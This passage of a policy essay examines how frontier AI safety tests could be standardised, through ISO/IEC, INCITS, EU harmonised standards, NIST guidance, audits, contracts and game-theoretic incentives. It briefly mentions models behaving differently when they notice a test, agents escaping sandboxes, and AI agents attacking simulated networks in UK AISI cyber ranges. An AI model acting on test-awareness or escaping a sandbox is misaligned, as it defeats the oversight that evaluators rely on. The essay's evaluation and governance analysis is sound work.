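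The case for government involvement is strongest in setting the pass mark for a safety test, because no experiment can settle what it should be. Setting it means weighing the interests of people who would use the model against those of people whose computers it might break into. Most of the people at risk will never join a consortium or subscribe to a working group's mailing list. But voters can remove a government that chooses badly, and a developer that thinks a regulator has treated it unfairly can go to court.

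Formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a different kind of authority from a consortium. They represent countries, and governments are used to relying on their documents. Both are private organisations, and their standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. But World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A test method from ISO and IEC could therefore enter the laws of many countries, which a consortium would struggle to achieve on its own.

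### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC do their AI work through a joint committee, SC 42, which they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Suppose BSI wanted to turn the capture-the-flag test method into an international standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' rulebook, the work would normally go through six stages:

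1. Proposal: BSI submits an outline and explains why people need the standard. Two-thirds of the committee members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise experts to do the work.
2. Drafting: Those experts form a working group and write the text. They would probably argue here over whether to allow thirty messages or fifty.
3. Committee draft: Each national body collects comments at home and sends them in, and the working group considers them and revises the text.
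4. Enquiry: National bodies, including those outside the committee, have twelve weeks to vote and comment on a full draft.
5. Approval: If the enquiry led to technical changes, the national bodies vote again on a final text.
6. Publication: ISO and IEC publish the standard, which they must then review at least every five years.

At the enquiry and approval stages, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If thirty committee members cast the only votes, a result of 21 to 9 would meet the first condition but fail the second. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes submitted without a technical reason.

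ISO and IEC also tell their committees to seek consensus, meaning that no important interest sustains its opposition on a point of substance. But they ultimately decide by counting votes, so a delegation that has found a real flaw can lose by 29 to 1. The IETF's rough consensus is meant to prevent this.

Individuals can also comment more directly at the IETF than at SC 42. An academic in Manchester who thought the message limit was too low could email an IETF working group the same day. To influence SC 42, the academic would have to join BSI's AI committee or persuade it to adopt the comment as a British one. National bodies often open a draft to public comment at the enquiry stage, but by then the working group has made most of its choices.

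| | IETF | ISO/IEC AI committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Anyone | Experts whom national bodies appoint, and approved partner organisations |
| Who decides | Chairs judge rough consensus, then the IESG approves | National bodies, with one vote each |
| Who can read the drafts | Anyone, free | Mainly participants, until the enquiry |
| Who can read the result | Anyone, free | Usually only people who buy it |

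Equal votes give countries without a frontier developer a say over products that their citizens use. This is an advantage over SAFA, where three American companies would write the first drafts. Companies still take part, though, since many of the experts in national delegations work for them.

The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation should manage AI. It calls for policies, risk assessments and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. Companies choose their own tests, so a company could meet the standard without running any particular hacking test. Appia's members want to fill this gap with more exact criteria.

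### A US framework for frontier risks

Work has begun in the United States on a standard for frontier AI developers. In June 2026 the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which writes standards under ANSI's accreditation, was seeking participants from industry, government, universities and civil society to help develop a framework for managing risks specific to frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives new hacking and biological threats as examples of these risks.

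The framework will cover the whole process of managing risk, which normally runs from identifying a danger to watching for it after release. That suggests it will regulate a developer's procedures more than it will prescribe exact test methods. For example, it might require a developer to decide before testing what result would delay a release, without specifying the test or the result.

The project also makes industry and formal bodies harder to separate. Chris Meserole, who heads the companies' own Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the work and was due to chair a session on it at ANSI's summit in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Frontier developers may well supply much of the expertise, but ANSI's accreditation rules require a fair hearing for anyone the standard materially affects, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The reports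 on SAFA don't describe any of these protections.

The finished framework will be voluntary, but it could gain legal force because a 1995 US law tells federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. INCITS also prepares the American position for SC 42, so the framework could become the basis of an international proposal.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union connects standards to law more directly. The AI Act sets broad legal duties, and the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. Together they represent 34 national standards organisations, according to Euronews (2025). Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, prepares the drafts.

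Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity only after this citation. A company can comply another way, but it then has to show that its method meets the law. So although the standard is voluntary, it is very attractive, especially to smaller firms without many lawyers.

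So far, companies have had few standards to follow. The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. They also missed the next deadline, in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026. These standards cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, not frontier models as such.

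Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the size and diversity of JTC 21, and requirements in the Act that existing international standards did not cover. Broad representation makes a committee larger and more diverse, which slows the work because more people have to agree.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards could be available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). This was a sensible way to save time, but it worked partly by having fewer people write the drafts.

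In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, also gave the bodies more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Some of the rules will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. EN 18286 covers quality management, so it mainly deals with how a company organises its work. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month.

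Standards for frontier models are further behind. European Parliament Research found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Yet the Act already requires developers of the riskiest of these models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers that break the rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

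For now, the Commission directs developers to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally and externally valid. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. Signing the code can help a developer show that it complies, but doesn't bring the presumption of conformity. Europe therefore has the legal force that SAFA would lack, but doesn't yet have the standard test methods that its law refers to.

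### What government testers have written

Government institutes have moved faster by writing guidance instead of formal standards. In the US, CAISI, which is part of NIST, wrote NIST AI 800-2, whose first public draft came out on 30 January 2026. It is for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and it covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can run and score.

The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. Evaluators define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks, then set up and run the tests, and finally analyse and report the results. In the first stage, an evaluator who wanted to know whether a model could help a criminal hack into a hospital would have to consider whether student hacking contests are a useful test of that.

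NIST asked for comments by 31 March, including on which practices were established and which were only emerging. Anybody could email comments, but CAISI did not plan to publish them. On an Atom-style mailing list, everyone could have seen each objection and whether the editors answered it. Some commenters published their responses themselves. One from Princeton, *NIST benchmark reliability*, urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation, alongside accuracy. It also noted that the draft focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices apply to other aspects of their behaviour.

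In July 2026 the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its own guide, which builds on the NIST draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as support for third-party evaluators. Its most specific advice is about how to get a model's best performance without fooling oneself.

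Suppose an evaluator has 500 multiple-choice questions about hacking. The evaluator may need to try different instructions and settings, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. But someone who tries fifty prompts on all 500 questions and reports the best score may have found a prompt that happens to suit those questions. The network recommends splitting the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

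- An exploratory set of perhaps five questions, which the evaluator uses to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set of about 370, on which the evaluator tries out prompts and settings.
- A final set of about 125, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over and uses only for the reported score.

These numbers follow the guide's rule of thumb that 70–80% of the questions should go to tuning and 20–30% to the final test. The proportions matter less when there are plenty of questions.

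Evaluators should also run each question several times, report the uncertainty in the score and keep complete logs. If a language model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. They should start with a small run to catch mistakes before the full one, and read the transcripts of failures and odd results. A model might have failed because it misread the format, or succeeded because someone left the solution in a file. If its output includes a remark that this seems to be a test, the evaluator should report that too, since the model may behave differently with real users.

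An evaluator who did all this would produce a much more trustworthy number than one who only ran the software. But the guide doesn't cover much of what people mean by safety testing, including attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The network's members plan to work on AI agents next and have published separately on questions they consider unresolved.

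Both documents are voluntary, but they could gain some force if a customer wrote them into a contract or a regulator treated them as evidence of good practice. It is encouraging that ten members could agree on the guide, though agreement is easier when there is no penalty for ignoring the result.

### The White House deadlines and the bills in Congress

The US government has so far relied mainly on promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their heads had questioned the need for new AI rules. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord contained four commitments but no dates, and that the companies agreed on dates only in December.

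By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a timetable for technical controls. The White House says these controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, each company must have "minimum internal standards" for the controls. The companies will also aim to have a committee of independent board members meet and review compliance by then.

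The word "internal" matters because the published commitments don't mention a common test or a public body to write one, so each company apparently sets its own minimum. One company's auditor might check whether its agents can escape a sandbox, while another's might only check that somebody reviews the logs. Both companies could meet the January deadline, but nobody could compare them.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the auditors are to start a month before the standards are due. The auditors could use the NIST draft or the network's guide instead, at least for benchmarks. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. The companies also hire the auditors, which resembles the conflict of interest that Nguyen and colleagues saw in credit ratings.

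Three bills in Congress, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would each put safety testing under the new Commerce Department regulator that Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe. Dario Amodei wanted a similar agency with the power to block releases.

A regulator responsible for the tests could adopt methods from NIST or INCITS instead of writing every test itself. It could then add the parts that need public authority, such as which developers must run a test and what result is acceptable. That division of labour seems better than asking one body to do everything, because technical groups could argue about message limits while officials who answer to Congress decided how much risk to accept. But it would need an act of Congress, unlike the companies' December deadlines.

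### Slowness, paywalls and politics

Europe's record is critics' best evidence that formal bodies are too slow. The Commission partly agrees, and in October 2026 it proposed a new standardisation law that would cut the average time to set a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The law would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim drafts to help show that they comply. If a standard wasn't ready, the Commission could fall back on "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself.

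Four years is still a long time in AI, whose developers release new models several times a year. The fallback is a better answer because it stops a deadlocked committee from delaying a law indefinitely, though it gives up some of the broad agreement that is supposed to justify a formal standard. Another part of the proposal would let other standards organisations contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, writes that open-source groups would benefit significantly from the changes, so Europe's formal system may become somewhat more like the IETF's.

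The complaint about paywalls is harder to answer on principle. A citizen can read the AI Act for free, but may have to pay to read the standard that explains how to comply with it. The standards bodies reply that sales help fund their work. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards requested by two non-profits (Euronews (2024)). The ruling strengthens the case for free access, but someone would have to replace the lost income, which governments could do fairly easily for the small number of standards on frontier AI.

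Outsiders have to pay for the final text, and they also can't see how the committee arrived at it. JTC 21 shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants. The European Ombudsman recorded that the Commission cited data protection and copyright in its answer to a complaint about this. An author at the AI Standards Hub built a free website to track the drafts because following them had required inside access.

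Replying to a lobbying watchdog, the Commission called transparency a key principle of standardisation (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)). Committee chairs remind participants of a mandatory code of conduct at the start of each meeting. This may improve behaviour in the room, but it doesn't show outsiders which company argued for a weaker rule. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to secure more openness from the bodies writing the AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Atom's public mailing list was plainly more transparent.

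Political pressure is a danger wherever a government controls the tests. An official could ease a test for a friendly company or use one to punish a critic, and secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. In September 2026 a group of advocates asked President Trump to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). They supported the administration's aim of making AI safe but argued that the framework "must be public".

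Supporters of public authority can reply that companies also face pressure, from investors and from rivals about to release a model, and that citizens have fewer ways to challenge that pressure. A law can require a regulator to publish its criteria and give reasons, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores those requirements. These protections depend on having such a law, and the American arrangements of 2026 rest mostly on executive orders and voluntary promises, so they offer a weaker form of public authority.

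National rivalry could also stop governments from agreeing on tests. A country might favour methods on which its own companies' models score well, or refuse to explain a hacking test that it considers a military secret. The international network includes the United States, the European Union and Japan but not China, whose developers make the best open models. SC 42 includes both American and Chinese delegations, and neither country can pass or block a standard by its vote alone. But a committee with such varied members may choose vague wording that every delegation can accept. Governments seem most likely to agree on how to run and report a test, because they can use the same method and still set different pass marks.

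## Would rivals follow a safety standard without being made to?

Even if governments agreed on how to run a test, each developer would still decide whether to run it. Competitors follow many compatibility standards without a law requiring it, but they usually need outside pressure to follow safety requirements. The economics of standards helps explain why.

### When an agreement holds by itself

Suppose two firms must each choose format A or format B. Each firm gets a payoff of 2 if they choose the same format and 0 if they don't. The first number in each cell of the table is Firm 1's payoff.

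| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both firms use A, either one's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it switched alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. The only difficulty is finding out what the other firm will do.

Each firm usually prefers its own format. Say Firm 1 gets 3 and Firm 2 gets 1 if both use A, and the reverse if both use B. Firm 2 may argue for B for months, but if Firm 1 commits to A, Firm 2 does better by following (1) than by refusing (0). Such an agreement can be hard to reach, but it is stable once made.

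Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared ways of reaching a common standard. Firms in a committee negotiate before they commit, while in a market one firm commits first and hopes the rest will follow. The committee is slower, because each firm can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. But it is more likely to produce a single format, since firms in a market may commit to different formats at the same time. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the committee performed better even after accounting for the delay. A hybrid, in which firms negotiate but are free to go ahead on their own, did better still. Atom's history looks like the hybrid, since Blogger was publishing Atom feeds while the working group was still arguing.

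### When each firm would rather the other paid

Now suppose the two firms are AI developers, each deciding whether to run a full safety test before a release. The developer that runs the test loses 3 in computing, staff time and delay. Both developers gain 2 from it, perhaps because it reduces the chance of an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry.

If both developers test, each gets 2 from its own test and 2 from its rival's, minus the cost of 3, for a payoff of 1. If only one tests, it gets 2 − 3 = −1, while its rival gets 2 at no cost. The next table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

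| This developer's choice | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1 | −1 |
| Skip the test | 2 | 0 |
| Skip the test and pay a penalty of 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Without a penalty, a developer gains exactly 1 by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So neither tests and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both tested. Meeting to discuss the problem doesn't help much, because a developer that believed its rival's promise to test would still gain by skipping.

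Any penalty above 1 reverses this. With a penalty of 1.5, testing is better in both columns, so both developers test and neither incurs the penalty. A reward of 1.5 for testing, such as a contract open only to tested models, would also lead both to test.

But the penalty has to apply to both developers. If only one faced it, that developer would test and get −1 while its rival got 2. So a company could sincerely want a binding rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone. This may be part of why the heads of frontier developers asked for federal oversight before they planned a voluntary body.

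For a penalty to work, developers must also expect to be caught. If an inspector would notice only one skipped test in five, the penalty has to be five times as large as it would if every skipped test were noticed.

### What the testing game leaves out

Frontier developers already run many safety tests, which they wouldn't do if the game included all their incentives. A test can reveal faults that would embarrass the developer, and it can reassure customers. If these private benefits are worth more than 1 to a developer, it will test regardless of what its rival does. The game therefore best fits tests that a developer wouldn't run for its own benefit, such as one that adds three weeks to a launch or could stop it altogether.

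Liability works like a penalty, because a court might make a developer pay for harm that a reasonable test would have prevented. But the victim would first have to trace the harm to the model, which could be hard if criminals had used it to write part of an attack.

Rivals also choose again at every release whether to test. Suppose each developer keeps testing only as long as the other does. A developer that skips a test gains 1 at once, then loses 1 at every later release because both have stopped testing. If the chance of another release is always above one-half, the expected losses outweigh the gain. So cooperation can survive without a penalty, but only if each developer can see whether the other tested. It could also break down if one of them thought its next model would put it permanently ahead.

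The largest omission is the public. The payoffs in the table include only what the two developers gain and lose, not the benefit to a hospital that avoids an attack. The developers could solve their own problem by agreeing on a weak test that suits them both but leaves the hospital vulnerable.

### An interface that rivals adopted

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is close to the coordination game. It gives AI programs a common way to use outside tools, such as a calendar or a company's database. Connecting ten AI programs to a hundred tools could otherwise take a thousand separate connectors. If they all support the same interface, 110 implementations are enough, one for each program and each tool.

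Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. OpenAI announced its support in March 2025 and Google in April, although both compete directly with Anthropic and no law required them to support it. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four routes to compatibility, and MCP took the one they call "following a leader". Feed readers that support both RSS and Atom took another of the four, handling several formats at once. Anthropic handed MCP to the Linux Foundation's AAIF in December 2025. Its main rivals had already adopted the protocol by then, so they can't have required a neutral host, though having one may make them more comfortable relying on MCP.

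MCP is good evidence that frontier developers will share a standard that makes their products more useful, but much weaker evidence that they will share one for safety testing. Adopting MCP let a developer offer its customers more tools and, as with Atom, didn't require it to delay a product or reveal a bad result. Even in MCP, security came after connection. The first version didn't specify how a tool should check that a program had permission to use it, and Anthropic added this in March 2025.

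### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was just as simple technically, but it would have cost advertising companies money. It was a signal that web browsers sent with each page request to tell the site that the user didn't want companies to track their browsing. Firefox added it in January 2011, and Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome had all followed by the end of 2012. Browser makers could add it with very little work, but advertising companies would have had to give up data that they used to choose advertisements.

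The W3C formed a working group in September 2011. It began with nearly 70 companies, trade associations, advocacy groups and experts, according to *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C Do Not Track*, a statement from NAI, an association of online advertising firms. The group had to specify what the Do Not Track signal looked like and what a company should do on receiving it, and the second task caused most of the trouble.

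In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the industry's self-regulatory body, offered a compromise. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that the proposal would have limited companies' ability to keep the addresses of pages a user visited, but still let them record the user's presumed interests, such as travel. The working group rejected the proposal in July, after nearly two years of discussion, thousands of emails and eight face-to-face meetings. The two co-chairs wrote the decision and explained it in W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum*.

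People on both sides then left. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate, quit in July because he saw no viable path to consensus. The DAA followed and said it would develop its own way for users to refuse tracking, as AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group* reports. The chairs could overrule the DAA's text but couldn't make its members follow a different one.

NAI later counted barely a dozen remaining participants and argued that any standard they produced would represent only a small fraction of the industry. NAI was not neutral, since its members stood to lose data. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand* blames publishers and advertisers for refusing to respect the signal, and browser companies for hardly trying to implement a related part of the specification. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, the end date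 in its *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016). Too few companies had put the specification into use, so the W3C published it as a Note, which doesn't have the status of a W3C standard.

California later gave legal force to a signal similar to Do Not Track, the Global Privacy Control, which users can send to tell a site not to sell their data. In 2022 the retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case based partly on its failure to honour the signal. Companies that ignored Do Not Track had faced no comparable penalty.

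### The AI Preferences group

The IETF took on a related conflict in January 2025, when it created the AI Preferences working group. AI developers collect web pages to train their models, and many publishers want a simple way to refuse. The group is supposed to define a vocabulary for these preferences and a way to attach them to content. One of its chairs is Mark Nottingham, who co-edited the Atom format.

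The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training, so the group can define what a publisher's signal means but cannot make anyone obey it. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have participated actively, while OpenAI has contributed very little.

Agreement seemed close in June 2025, but participants were split over a broad category for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Open Future (2026), which followed the talks, calls the two positions "irreconcilable". The editors kept the category in the draft, and when the chairs issued a last call that September, several participants raised fundamental objections.

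One objection was that AI is a technique and not a purpose, as IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a publisher that refused all AI might also be refusing to appear in search results. The editors then proposed categories based on what people do with the content, such as training a model or showing search results. In their slides for the next IETF meeting, the chairs acknowledged that the last call had failed and moved the target from August 2025 to August 2026.

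The new categories also caused arguments. At a three-day meeting in April 2026, participants discussed whether a search engine could translate an excerpt or had to show it verbatim, and 75% of those polled wanted to remove the word "verbatim". IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record a proposal to state that the document aims to make preferences understood, not to mandate compliance. The draft Keller and Thomson (2026) edited that month warned that none of its contents reflected consensus.

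Other opponents thought the work could go too far. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble (2026) argued in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet. Journalists and researchers rely on it, as do AI companies.

The delay left room for competing vocabularies. The internet company Cloudflare launched one in September 2025, and a group backed mainly by American publishers released another soon after, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. By early November 2026 the working group had provisionally settled most of its definitions of AI training and search, but it was still arguing about other uses of AI and had not finished a standard.

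### The signal that four developers chose

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a shared way to refuse training. Publishers would put it in robots.txt, a file that many websites already use to give instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Previously a publisher had to write separate instructions for each company's crawler. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces this example:

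```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

It asks every participating company not to train on any page of the site except those under `/press-kit/`. Microsoft will honour such instructions from 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months", and Anthropic had begun building support but gave no date.

The signal is not an IETF standard. It comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual draft by Kelley, an Anthropic employee, and the working group had not considered it as of early November. Cooper points out that this may not matter if the four companies' support persuades websites to use the signal. The draft borrows the working group's definition of AI training, so the result resembles Farrell and Saloner's hybrid: the committee supplied the definition, and large firms went ahead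 without waiting for it to finish.

The new signal mainly standardizes how a website refuses AI training, which developers such as OpenAI already let websites do through separate controls. That makes it closer to a shared format than to a new safety requirement, so four rivals accepting it voluntarily doesn't clearly contradict the testing game's prediction that rivals won't accept a restraint unless forced. The companies could still lose some data, because more publishers may refuse once refusing is easy.

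The draft also leaves out most of what the working group found hardest. It has no separate preference for search or for AI-generated answers, although Google will apply the training signal to Gemini answers that draw on web pages. The law also played some part. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary, but companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting machine-readable preferences, and a shared signal makes that commitment easier to keep.

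### Why a reporting format falls between the two games

A shared format for reporting test results has features of both games. Everyone benefits when results are easier to compare, but the developer with the worst result can lose some customers.

Suppose the format is worth 2 to each of two developers, and the one with the lower score loses 3 in sales. A developer that already expects to come second would get 2 − 3 = −1 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it stays out. If each developer instead has an even chance of coming second, as far as either knows, both expect 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 from joining, and both join. A standards body should therefore try to get commitments before anyone has seen the results. It would also need a way to hold the loser to its promise afterwards, such as an agreement that covers several releases.

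If most developers publish their results, customers may suspect that a developer that doesn't is hiding something, which gives it a reason to take part. This pressure works only if people notice the missing results, which is a practical reason to require developers to mark an item as "withheld" instead of leaving it blank.

Frontier developers are mostly absent from Every Eval Ever. They may fear being compared, or they may have little interest in a young project, but nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

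### Contracts and the payment-card standard

Rival companies have enforced a demanding security standard without relying mainly on the law. In 2004 the large card companies combined their separate security rules for businesses that handle card payments into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. In 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain it.

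The standard sets specific requirements, for example that a shop must not store the three-digit security code from a customer's card after the bank has approved the payment. The council writes the standard and approves the assessors, but the card companies enforce the standard through a chain of contracts. Visa's rules bind the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank's contract binds the shop. If the shop doesn't comply, Visa can charge the bank, and the bank can pass on the charge or stop handling the shop's payments. The largest merchants need a yearly outside assessment, while many small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

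In the testing game, losing the ability to take cards is a penalty well above 1 for most shops. The card companies had good reason to impose it, because stolen card numbers cost them and their banks money. The system still has weaknesses. The American retailer Target said it had passed an assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it.

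The case suggests that contracts can enforce a safety standard, but it doesn't show that companies will restrain themselves. The card companies wrote most of these rules for shops, whereas the developers planning SAFA would write rules for themselves. It is also unclear who could enforce a standard in AI as Visa does for card payments. Cloud companies control the computing power that many developers need, but two of them, Google and Microsoft, also build frontier models. Large business customers are more independent, and they could require a test in their contracts if enough of them asked for the same one.

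### Audit, insurance and government purchasing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could check what developers do. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, which could include a model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. They would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would also look at models the company uses only internally.

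The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and relies heavily on information that the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and a view of the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 would require auditors to take much less on trust. At the top level they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet.

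Better audits raise the chance of catching a developer that skips a test or misreports one. If that chance rose from one in five to four in five, the penalty needed in the game would fall from 5 to 1.25. An audit without a penalty might still change behaviour by embarrassing a developer, but the developer could decide to accept the embarrassment.

The plan would have insurers and government buyers help create the penalty. Governments would decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and would require frontier developers that sell to government to have explicit cover for those risks. An insurer that expected to pay for an accident could charge an unaudited developer more. Governments would also make audits a condition of some purchases, with the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence. Both methods depend on the developer wanting the policy or the sale. Insurance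 also works less well for disasters too large for an insurer to cover.

Developers would often pay their own auditors, so the proposal includes safeguards against lenient ones. Auditors would disclose financial ties, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. A separate body, with standards approved by the government, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business from the plan, though such organisations also have much of the expertise.

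Auditors would still need a standard to audit against. Without a shared one, an auditor may have to rely heavily on the company's own safety policy, and a company that promises little can pass easily. A standards body would therefore be useful even if it had no power over developers. An insurer or a government could require an audit against the body's test method and penalize developers that don't comply.

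### What a legal order can add

A law can bind a developer that won't sign a contract or buy insurance. The bills in Congress would do this for safety testing, while the six companies that promised to hire auditors by the end of December face no legal penalty if they don't.

Britain has already imposed a rule on one of the questions that divided the AI Preferences group. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let online publishers keep their content out of its AI features for British users, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries in search results. Chan (2026) reports that the regulator called this a "world first". The regulator could act without publishers, developers and open-access campaigners first agreeing on a definition of AI use.

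Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that Google has nine months to comply with the order and that publishers doubt how much the control will protect them. But Google said it would offer the control worldwide, so an order from one country can change a company's behaviour elsewhere. A developer might be less willing to apply a costly safety test worldwide, particularly if failing it would block a release in every market.

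## Is safety testing settled enough to standardize?

A regulator that orders developers to run a safety test has to say which test. Some critics think nobody knows enough yet to choose, and that a standard would lock in today's bad tests. Others reply that testers improve their methods by sharing them, and that a standards body could begin by standardizing how people report results.

The critics can borrow an argument from Atom's designers. The RSS Advisory Board quotes Bray as writing that the time to standardize a technology is "not when you're first struggling to invent" it. Bray (2004) gave XML as an example of standardizing properly. Its designers started from SGML, an older markup language, and kept only the parts that people knew worked. They added support for Unicode, a proven way of representing the world's scripts, and invented almost nothing. Microsoft's *Standards conventions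 design patterns whatever works*, a blog post written while Atom's success was still uncertain, recommended standardizing what people had tried in the field, not what came "direct from the lab".

Much of AI testing is still at the research stage. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, from the research organisation RAND, calls the science of evaluating general-purpose AI "nascent and evolving", but RAND still found enough common ground to offer advice on every stage of a test. Abbate and Lekas, writing for a software industry association, complained that an earlier NIST draft on misuse went beyond what the science of measurement could support, making many of its recommended practices "aspirational rather than actionable". The association's members would have had to follow those practices, so it had an interest in objecting to them.

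Standards can also go out of date. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose AI, and their publishers update them less often than developers update their own safety frameworks.

### How the budget changes the score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often about the length of a short word, and the tester decides how many tokens a model may use on a task. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One is a corporate network with a 32-step attack, and the other is an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance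 by up to 59%.

A gain that large would take a model from ten completed steps on the smaller budget to about sixteen on the larger one. Each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. An attacker could get this improvement without special skill by buying more tokens.

The 59% gain is the largest, not a typical one, and testers did fewer long runs. In UK AISI's chart for the corporate network, several models' scores are averaged over fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. The institute still expects scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. In other tests by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. If that continues, a standard with a fixed token budget would understate the abilities of each generation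 of models by more than the last.

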